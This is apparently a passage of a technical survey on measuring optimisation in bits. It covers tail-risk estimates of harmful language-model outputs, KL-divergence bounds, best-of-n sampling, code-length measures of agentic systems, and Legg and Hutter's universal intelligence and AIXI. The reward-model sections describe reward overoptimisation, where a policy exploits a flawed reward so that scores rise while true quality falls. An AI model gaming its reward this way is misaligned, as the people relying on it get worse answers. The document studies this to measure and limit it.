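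Agreement between runs shows only that the sampling error is small. The values treated as true also have sampling error. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 2³² strings, so the estimate of its log-probability has a standard error of 0.7 bits.

### Whole answers from larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Across 313 requests and five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

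This check works only for events that are not too rare. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. At a probability of one in 1,000, the ordinary sample contains about ten harmful answers, which gives a 95% interval of 9.1 to 11.0 bits. One of the estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², or 37.5 bits, which plain sampling could not confirm. When Angell and colleagues had that request reworded in 25 ways, the highest estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 9.4 bits, so the baseline has to specify the exact wording.

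In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) also estimate the probabilities of rare texts, but they find those texts by a random walk through whole texts instead of by altering the model.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested importance sampling and extrapolation on the same samples. They had trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to write secure code, which made insecure code so rare that counting it directly would take too many samples. They made it common again by reversing and exaggerating the training's effect on the model's word choices. They then took 1,024 samples from the altered model and used them to estimate the rate of insecure code before the alteration. For importance sampling, they reweighted the insecure programs in the sample. For extrapolation, they assumed that the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line as the alteration is removed, and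 calculated the slope from the probabilities of those same programs.

Thirty-seven of the 41 extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three (1.6 bits) of direct counts. Twelve of the 41 involved longer pieces of code, and the table shows the four of these with the largest errors. A positive error means that the method underestimated the probability of failure.

| True failure rate | Share of real failures whose program also appeared in the altered sample | Extrapolation error, bits | Importance sampling error, bits |
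|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | −0.4 | +6.3 |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | +0.2 | −3.5 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | +3.1 | +4.6 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | −2.3 | −0.4 |

In the first row, the altered model failed often, but with different programs from the original model. Importance sampling cannot give weight to a program that never appears in the sample. Its 95% interval was only 1.3 bits wide and missed the direct count by more than five bits. In the second row, one rare program in the sample dominated the estimate. Extrapolation avoids this problem but depends on the line staying straight, and in the last row it did worse even though the sample contained most of the right programs. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which one to trust.

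### Forecasts for larger numbers of queries

Developers also want to know how bad the worst query will be after release, when users send far more queries than anyone tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extrapolation. They first measure the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). For the highest scores, they assume a straight line:

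log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then forecast the worst of 90,000 queries by finding the score that only one in 90,000 should exceed.

One experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful output for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The line's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 5.6 bits, compared with 2.4 orders, or 8 bits, for a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the log-normal curve 72% of the time. The line came within one order of magnitude in 72% of cases, so its remaining forecasts must have missed by several orders on average.

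The line was better than the log-normal curve at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given probability. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the curve. The curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, and a moderate error in its tail becomes a very large error in its estimate of how often extreme queries occur.

Jones and colleagues point out that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. They tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had measured, so a forecast for billions of queries relies on the line staying straight well beyond that range.

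For agents that act in the world, forecasting can be safer than importance sampling and splitting. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that these two methods work by causing many failures during the test, which can be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes training agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst results on a larger set. This could make forecasts more reliable, but only for agents trained in this way.

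### Functional information

Biologists use the same formula for molecules. Jack Szostak proposed a measure called functional information in 2003, and Robert Hazen and colleagues developed it in 2007. It is

*I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*),

where *F*(*E*) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as level *E*. This is Yudkowsky's formula with the configurations ranked by how well they perform the function.

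A laboratory can sample on a scale that would be hard to match in a simulation. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Szostak made a library of about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each containing a random chain of 80 amino acids. They selected the ones that bound to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and found four unrelated families. They estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds ATP about as well as these do, so the functional information is log₂ 10¹¹, or about 36.5 bits.

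This estimate is less certain than its decimal place implies. At a frequency of one in 10¹¹, the library should have contained about 60 such proteins, but the selection found only four, so the estimate assumes that it missed most of them. Without that assumption, four successes in 6 × 10¹² would give 40.4 bits. With so few successes, counting error alone would be about 0.7 bits.

The baseline is the random library of 80-amino-acid chains, with the amino acids in the proportions that the chemists' method produces. The selection step sets the level of function, since a protein has to bind ATP strongly enough to survive the washing. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, there would be about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains, and about 10⁹³ of them would bind ATP. Specifying one exact chain would take 346 bits, but specifying only that a chain binds ATP takes 36.5.

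Evolution mostly modifies existing proteins, so the figure doesn't measure how hard it was for evolution to produce an ATP-binding protein. If one in 1,000 mutants of some existing protein bound ATP, the same function would measure only about 10 bits relative to those mutants.

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) proposes functional information as a general quantity for evolving systems, comparable to mass or energy in other natural laws. For sand dunes, it suggests defining the degree of function as the smallest disturbance that would destroy the pattern. This ranks dunes, but to get a number of bits, someone would still have to choose a distribution of random sand arrangements and estimate what fraction are at least as stable as a given dune.

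### Search compared with a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare the cost of a search instead of the probability of its result. They define search efficiency as

log₁₀(cost of a random walk / cost of the organism's search),

so a score of 2 means that the organism reaches its goal at a hundredth of the cost.

Unlike Yudkowsky's formula, this measure distinguishes between the two programs that turn on all 20 switches. Suppose each test uses the same amount of resources. Trying random settings takes about a million tests on average. The program that flips one switch at a time takes 21 tests and scores 4.7, while exhaustive search takes half a million on average and scores 0.3.

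The score still depends just as much on the baseline. If the random search flips a switch at random and keeps the change only when it helps, it needs about 58 tests, and the program that scored 4.7 now scores 0.4. Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid this ambiguity by specifying a maximum-entropy random walk, which is not biased towards any of the available moves, although someone still has to decide which moves are available.

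One of their two cases is an amoeba that follows a chemical signal. If it starts at the closed end of a narrow channel 1 millimetre long, with food at the other end, the direct route takes 100 steps of 10 micrometres each. A walker that chooses its direction at random before each step takes 10,000 steps on average, so the amoeba scores 2. If the random walker keeps going for 100 micrometres before choosing again, it takes 1,000 steps on average, and the same amoeba scores 1. Real cells tend to keep moving in one direction for a while, so experimenters could measure how an amoeba moves without a signal and use that as the baseline.

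The other case is harder to settle by experiment. The heads of planarian flatworms disintegrate in a barium solution, and the worms grow new heads that tolerate barium. Suppose that this requires changing the activity of a particular set of ten genes. A blind search among 20,000 genes has about 3 × 10³⁶ sets of ten to try. If only 500 genes can respond to this kind of stress, there are about 2 × 10²⁰. The choice of baseline therefore changes the worm's score by 16 orders of magnitude, or 53 bits. To choose between them, we need to know which genes could have changed without any search, and we can't learn that by measuring how quickly the worms recover.

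## Estimating optimisation in bits from a model's own probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, so we can find the probability that it writes a particular text without sampling. We feed it the text, read off the probability of each token, and multiply these together. A paragraph of 200 tokens that average 2 bits each has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to estimate by sampling but can be calculated in one pass through the model.

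### Code length

The *code length* of a text is −log₂ of its probability. If a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2, the code length is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 bits, and the model writes that answer about once in 128 attempts. The name comes from data compression, where the best code for the model's probabilities stores the text in about that many bits.

A text's code length depends only on the probability of that text, while Yudkowsky's formula also counts every other outcome that is at least as good. If the model is the baseline, the code length is therefore an upper bound on the optimisation power needed to produce something as good. Adding the probabilities of other texts that are at least as good lowers the bound, but there are usually too many ways to word an answer to list them all.

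When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might write first, and a single pass gives the probability after only one piece of reasoning. We therefore still have to sample the reasoning, but we can compute the answer's probability after each sample instead of sampling until the answer appears.

### A limit on reliable optimisation

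Code lengths also make it easy to estimate the KL divergence between a trained model and the model it started from. We sample answers from the trained model, calculate each one's code length under both models, and average the difference. This works even if the original model would almost never have written those answers.

The KL divergence limits how much optimisation a system can achieve reliably. Suppose a policy π always lands in a target set *S*, which has probability *p*(*S*) under the baseline *p*. Let *p_S* be the baseline restricted to the target, so that *p_S*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*p*(*S*) for every outcome in *S*. Replacing *p*(*x*) with *p*(*S*) × *p_S*(*x*) gives

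*D*(π ‖ *p*) = Σ π(*x*) log₂ [π(*x*)/*p*(*x*)]

= Σ π(*x*) log₂ [π(*x*)/*p_S*(*x*)] − log₂ *p*(*S*)

= *D*(π ‖ *p_S*) − log₂ *p*(*S*).

A KL divergence is never negative, so *D*(π ‖ *p*) is at least −log₂ *p*(*S*). If *S* contains all the outcomes at or above some level, −log₂ *p*(*S*) is the optimisation power of reaching that level. A policy with a KL divergence of 8 bits from *p* therefore can't guarantee a 9-bit result.

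The two are equal when π equals *p_S*, meaning the policy chooses among good outcomes in the same proportions as the baseline. Sampling from the baseline until a draw lands in the target achieves this. For the switches, a program that always gets at least 17 on has a KL divergence of at least 9.6 bits. If it always produces the same setting, the divergence is 20 bits, even if that setting has only 17 on, so a large KL divergence doesn't prove that the results are good.

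The minimum KL divergence is lower for a system that sometimes fails. It is 8.2 bits for a system that turns on at least 17 switches in 90% of attempts, and 3.8 bits for one that does so in half of them.

### The best of *n* samples

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* outcomes from the baseline and keeps the one that ranks highest. If there are no ties, we can give each outcome a position between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the baseline that ranks below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any position. The best of *n* draws is below position *u* only if all of them are, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Two results follow, here in natural units (nats), each worth 1.44 bits:

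average optimisation power = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

KL divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 1,024, the average optimisation power is 10.8 bits and the KL divergence is 8.6 bits. The average can exceed the divergence because the bound applies to a level that the policy always reaches. Best-of-1,024 sampling reaches at least 8.4 bits in 95% of cases, but no level above zero is certain.

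The average is higher because lucky results count for more in the optimisation score than in the KL divergence. Sampling 1,024 times multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1,024, so no outcome contributes more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to the average that defines the KL divergence. The optimisation score has no such limit, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits. Even a single random draw scores 1.44 bits on average, although its KL divergence is zero.

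There is still a limit on the average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a general inequality for any score *f*, again in nats:

average of *f* under π ≤ *D*(π ‖ *p*) + ln(average of e^*f* under *p*).

The last term is infinite for the optimisation score itself, so we multiply the score by a number between 0 and 1 before applying the inequality, and choose the number that gives the tightest limit. With a KL divergence of 8.6 bits, no policy can have an average score above 13.2 bits.

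Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is only an upper bound, though many papers had used it as if it were exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which is better. The true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however large *n* is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when *n* samples are unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long texts. For the 20 switches, where many settings tie, the best of 1,024 samples averages 9.6 bits of optimisation, with a KL divergence of 8.3 bits.

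### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The predictions are imperfect, so after some point higher scores no longer mean better answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, published in 2022, used KL divergence to measure the amount of optimisation. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats (14.4 bits) before true quality began to fall. Best-of-*n* sampling would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence.

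Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this under controlled conditions. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and used the large one to check the results. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

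*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for similar gains. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a model increase its KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted true quality against the smaller reward model's score.

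By the proof above, if a policy always succeeds, its KL beyond the minimum is *D*(π ‖ *p_S*), which measures how far its choice among good answers differs from the baseline's. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the example of a model with three correct answers, to which it assigns probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. The model is right half the time, so a policy can always be right with a KL of only 1 bit from the model. A policy that always gives the first answer has a KL of 3.3 bits and is no more accurate. Dymetman argues that training for correctness tends to push real models towards a few answers in this way, because they can't exactly represent the policy with the lowest KL.

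*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy answers supplied by someone else. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy on a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the original model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot about other tasks. In a small image-classification experiment, the researchers identified the fully accurate set of answers closest to the original model. A network trained to copy those answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of how much a model has changed, whether or not the change was an improvement.

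*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' square-root formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the inequality above limits the average gain to σ√(2*K*), where *K* is the KL divergence in nats. For best-of-1,024 sampling, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations and the actual gain is about 3.2.

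*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) points out that no algorithm can beat such a limit, but that gains can grow in proportion to KL if very high rewards are less rare. The optimisation score can grow this way because each extra bit of score only halves the probability of reaching it. Doubling the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling from 8.6 to 17.2 bits therefore nearly doubles the average score in bits, but increases a bell-curve reward by about 40%.

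A policy also needs information about the goal. Aouad and colleagues showed that when a reward model learns from *M* comparisons between answers, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest true quality followed √(log *M*) closely, although log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. After a certain point, more KL therefore brings no further improvement unless the reward model gets more data.

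KL divergence gives little protection against rare extremes, because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios. Suppose a policy behaves like the baseline 99% of the time and otherwise produces an outcome that has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the baseline. Its KL divergence is only 0.3 bits, although each of those rare outcomes represents 40 bits of optimisation. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratios themselves, and for this policy it is about 100 million. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) cites a proof that penalising chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't give against exploiting a flawed reward.

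### Measuring agentic systems by code length

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) uses code length to measure a model together with its tools, documents and checking programs. An encoder sees a target, such as a chess game or the answer to a question, and sends a message from which a decoder must reconstruct it. Both have the same model and tools, so the message needs to contain only what these don't supply. A system is rated better if the message takes fewer bits.

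If the decoder has to reproduce the target exactly, they use arithmetic coding. This starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual first token's part, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. The final interval's width equals the target's probability, and specifying a point inside it takes fewer than 2 bits more than the code length.

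If many outputs would be acceptable, they use seed coding. A seed is a number that fixes all of a model's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same output. The encoder tries *N* seeds and sends the number of one that works, which takes log₂ *N* bits, rounded up. If none works, the encoder falls back on arithmetic coding of the exact target. One more bit tells the decoder which method to use:

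message length = 1 + (log₂ *N* if a seed works, otherwise the exact code length).

A component's value is the average number of bits it saves. The experiments used small models and between 64 and 100 examples each, except the reversed-text experiment, which used about a million characters.

| Task | Component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed English text, per byte | A program that reverses text | 2.88 | 0.74 |
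| Chess games, per move | A list of legal moves | 9.83 | 6.55 |
| Hidden parts of proteins, per protein | A related protein as a template | 200.65 | 116.80 |
| Answers to questions, per answer | Relevant documents | 24.46 | 6.17 |
| New proteins of a given family, per protein | Repair after feedback | 402.99 | 27.58 |

In the chess experiment, the system removes illegal moves and rescales the model's probabilities for the rest. This reduces the loss by 3.28 bits, which suggests that the model had typically given legal moves only about 10% of its probability. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so giving each the same probability would produce a loss of about 5 bits. The system's loss is still 6.55 bits, which is worse than that baseline. It also predicts the moves players made, including mistakes, whereas a measure of optimisation would need to rank moves by quality.

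The template experiment shows the main advantage of code length. Neither system would guess all the hidden parts of a protein correctly by chance, so both would have a success rate of zero. But the template saves 84 bits, so it typically makes the correct sequence about 10²⁵ times as likely. It improved the predictions for 71 of the 100 proteins and worsened them for 24. Qin and Zhang argue that a component which raises the probability of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ looks useless on a chart of success rates but saves 90 bits.

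In the retrieval experiment, relevant documents shortened the code for all 100 answers. Irrelevant ones saved 2.95 bits on average but made 24 answers harder to predict. With both kinds together, an answer took 7.34 bits, nearly as few as with the relevant ones alone. These figures are for the exact wording of each answer, so the model may have been more likely to answer correctly than they imply.

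### Code length against computing power

Another experiment compressed short children's stories. The encoder sent a summary and one of eight seeds, which the decoder used to write a story. Another language model judged whether this story had the same characters, events, conflict and ending as the original. If it didn't, the encoder sent the exact story, which took 445.5 bits on average. Qin and Zhang varied how many summaries the encoder could try before choosing the one that gave the shortest message.

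| Summaries tried | Bits per story | Stories successfully rebuilt from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292.1 | 64% |
| 2 | 238.9 | 84% |
| 4 | 202.9 | 95% |
| 8 | 175.3 | 100% |
| 16 | 154.1 | 100% |
| 32 | 137.8 | 100% |
| 64 | 127.5 | 100% |

Up to eight summaries, much of the saving comes from sending fewer stories in full. After that, further savings come only from finding shorter summaries. A curve like this answers part of Tyler's objection that optimisation power ignores effort, because it shows how much the saving grows with each increase in computing.

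However, optimisation power measures how unlikely a single random attempt would be to do as well, so the number of bits saved does not measure it. Trying 64 summaries instead of one shortens the message by 165 bits, but the best of 64 random attempts averages at most about 7 bits of optimisation power.

### The protein-repair result

The largest saving in the experiments, 375 bits, comes from a task in which the system must produce a protein that a checking program accepts as a member of a given family. Without feedback, the system randomly alters known members of the family, makes up to 32 attempts, and succeeds for 68% of the targets. With feedback, it starts from the same attempts, is told which characteristic short sequences are missing, tries to repair them, and succeeds for 98%.

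This improvement is worth log₂(0.98/0.68) = 0.53 bits as a ratio of success rates. If all the targets were equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would rise from about 3.5% to 11.5%, which is worth 1.7 bits, and both figures are far below 375 bits.

The difference comes from the fallback. By the stated rules, a success costs 6 bits, 5 for the seed and 1 to indicate the method. The average of 402.99 bits without feedback then implies that each failure costs about 1,250 bits:

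0.68 × 6 + 0.32 × 1,247 ≈ 403.

With feedback, the same calculation gives about 1,085 bits per failure, roughly the number needed to specify a protein of 250 amino acids if all 20 kinds are equally likely. Repair prevents failures for 30 of the 100 targets, and each avoided failure saves over 1,000 bits.

Almost all of the 375-bit saving from repair depends on how many bits it takes to spell out a protein that the system failed to produce, and the task never required that exact protein. If a better compression method cut the length of a failure to 200 bits, the saving would fall to 58 bits, although both systems would produce exactly the same proteins. Qin and Zhang nevertheless present the 375 bits as more informative than the success rates and attribute them to the effort of searching for the missing sequences.

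(The 6 bits per success may not be exact. The version with feedback had a shorter code for 48 targets, but only the 32 failures could have improved if every success cost the same. Successes that needed more attempts were apparently charged more. This hardly changes the estimated cost of a failure.)

### When code length estimates optimisation power

Code length equals optimisation power if the probabilities come from the baseline and only one outcome is good enough, as with a password or an answer that must match a given string exactly. If several outcomes are good enough, the code length of any one of them exceeds the optimisation power by an amount that increases with the total probability of the others.

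It also matters which system the probabilities come from. A longer code under the baseline means more optimisation, but Qin and Zhang measure code length under the system being tested, where a shorter code is better. The difference between the two lengths measures how much more likely a particular target is under the system than under the baseline. This is a reasonable measure of improvement if the target is the only acceptable result, as with the hidden parts of proteins.

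A system can improve even as its code length for a given result increases, if other results are also acceptable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers assign very low probabilities to the reference answers. Cutting the probability of a correct answer from 1% to one in a million lowers the success rate on that question by only one percentage point but adds 13 bits to the code length. Training for success therefore does little to discourage confident errors, while a measure based on code length penalises them heavily.

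Seed coding comes closer to optimisation power because it accepts any result that is good enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, the first success comes after about 1/*P* attempts, and recording which attempt succeeded takes roughly −log₂ *P* bits. To produce codes of this length, the encoder would have to use fewer bits for earlier successes, rather than the same number for all of them, and keep searching until it succeeds, rather than fall back on the exact target. This would amount to estimating *P* by sampling, which again requires waiting for rare events.

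Wentworth's equivalence between utility and description length relies on a code designed for the goal, which gives better outcomes shorter descriptions. A language model's code gives shorter descriptions to text to which the model assigns a higher probability, so description length measures progress towards a goal only if more probable text is also better for that goal.

Code length also needs a limit on computing power. If a program can check whether an answer is acceptable, a decoder with unlimited time can try every seed until one works, and the encoder doesn't need to send anything. Qin and Zhang give this as a reason to make the limit part of the definition. Without the limit, solving a hard equation and adding two numbers would both take zero bits, as long as the decoder could check the answer and some seed produced it.

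## Universal intelligence and why it cannot be computed

Optimisation power scores a system on one goal at a time, whereas universal intelligence covers every task that a computer program could specify. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) informally defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula in their 2007 paper defines each part of that phrase exactly.

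### Building the formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of the results can change its guess if the coins are biased.

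Rewards are needed because many agents can't understand a goal stated in words. People train dogs with food for the same reason. Since the environment determines what earns a reward, describing an environment also describes the goal.

An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect, but calculating that total requires a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds while exploring and 1.0 per round afterwards. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, but some tasks require longer plans. Legg and Hutter didn't want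 the score to depend on a discount rate, so they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its own rewards are spread over time.

They take the "wide range" to be every such environment that is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. This includes random environments, since a program can give heads a probability of one half without predicting any coin toss. They point out that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

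There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Each has a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program, so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next term.

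The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the allowed environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. The score is therefore always between 0 and 1.

Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. Legg and Hutter rate it below a basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, since that learner gains some extra reward in a great many environments.

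### AIXI

An agent's universal intelligence can also be understood as the total reward it can expect from a lottery. The lottery picks an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and puts the agent in it without telling it which one. If the weights add up to less than 1, there is some chance that the agent gets no environment and no reward.

Hutter had already defined an agent called AIXI, from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi). AIXI starts with the weights as its probabilities for which environment it is in, updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises what the formula measures. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence.

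AIXI is best on average but not in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. AIXI would begin with no knowledge of roads, so a passenger would be much safer with software designed for driving.

### What a finite test can establish

Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and accept that any test of it will be imperfect. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if randomness were defined as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

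Four features of the formula make it hard to calculate.

| Obstacle | What a test can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity is uncomputable | A minimum weight for any environment with a known program | Whether a shorter program exists |
| There are infinitely many environments | The agent's results in a finite number of them | How much of the score the others contribute |
| Some programs never halt | The program's response, if it arrives within the time limit | Whether a program that hasn't responded is slow or stuck |
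| Rewards can continue for ever | The rewards so far | Whether a large reward comes later |

Endless rewards are the easiest problem to deal with. If an environment gives a reward of at most 2^(−*k*) in round *k*, the rewards after round 20 add up to less than a millionth. But the definition also allows an environment that gives no reward for a billion rounds and then gives a reward of 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) removes this difficulty by using the same discounting in every environment. With a discount rate of 0.95, rewards after round 100 can change the score by at most 0.006.

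The number of environments is also less of a problem than it seems. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) points out that a finite number of environments always determine all but a tiny part of the score. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that about 16 of the simplest could carry 95% of the weight. But we can't tell in general which ones they are, because their weights depend on complexity, which can't be computed.

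We can still put limits on the score. Suppose we have programs for different environments, all known to meet the conditions, and the programs' lengths give the environments a total weight of at least 0.6. If the agent's weighted rewards add up to 0.45, its score is at least 0.45. It is at most 0.85, because the remaining weight can't exceed 0.4. Finding more environments or shorter programs narrows this range but never closes it completely. The true weights add up to less than 1, partly because some programs never halt, and no program can calculate the shortfall.

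In practice, the range would probably be useless. If we had 300 programs, each at least 50 bits long, the total weight guaranteed by their lengths would be less than a trillionth, so the score could be almost anything from 0 to 1. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) adopts Legg and Hutter's measure as its definition, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. The sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and their weights.

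### Dependence on the reference machine

An agent's score would depend on the choice of reference machine even if Kolmogorov complexity could be computed, because program length varies between machines. Suppose agent 1 gets the full reward in environment A and none in any other, and agent 2 gets the full reward only in environment B. If the reference machine codes A in 2 bits and B in 5, agent 1 scores 0.25 and agent 2 scores 0.03. A machine that codes A in 5 bits and B in 2 reverses the ranking.

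The invariance theorem says that switching reference machines changes an environment's complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two machines' languages. But universal intelligence gives the most weight to environments with very short programs, and a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

If the translators are *c* bits long in each direction, a ranking is guaranteed to stay the same after the change only if one score is more than 2^(2*c*) times the other. With 10-bit translators, that is a factor of about a million. Scores may never differ by that much, because one of the allowed environments gives the full reward whatever the agent does. If its program is 10 bits long, every agent scores at least 1/1,024, so no score can be more than 1,024 times another.

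Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change the ranking, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hibbard showed how large the effect can be by constructing a machine that favours any chosen environment, such as chess. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" runs chess. Programs that begin with 1 to 20 zeros followed by a 1 never halt, and all other environments need 21 zeros before their usual program. Chess then has a weight of one half and all other environments together have less than a millionth, so an agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its expected reward at chess.

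Leike and Hutter proved that changing the machine used to measure intelligence can also bring AIXI's score close to zero. Suppose AIXI, built with an ordinary machine, starts by moving left. Another machine can assign 99.9% of the weight to an environment that gives full reward to any agent that starts by moving right and none to any other agent. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts by moving right scores at least 0.999.

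A bad machine can also make AIXI behave badly. Leike and Hutter choose a policy and a machine that gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the agent departs from it. An AIXI built with this machine follows the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so, and so never learns that departing would not end its rewards. If the policy is to predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, this AIXI does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine.

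### Attempts to choose a machine

One response is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine. The limit on translator length would also have to be very strict, since a machine that deters AIXI from departing from a policy may need only 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. They report that Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a natural machine by studying how easily machines simulate one another, but this failed because the probabilities never settle into a stable distribution.

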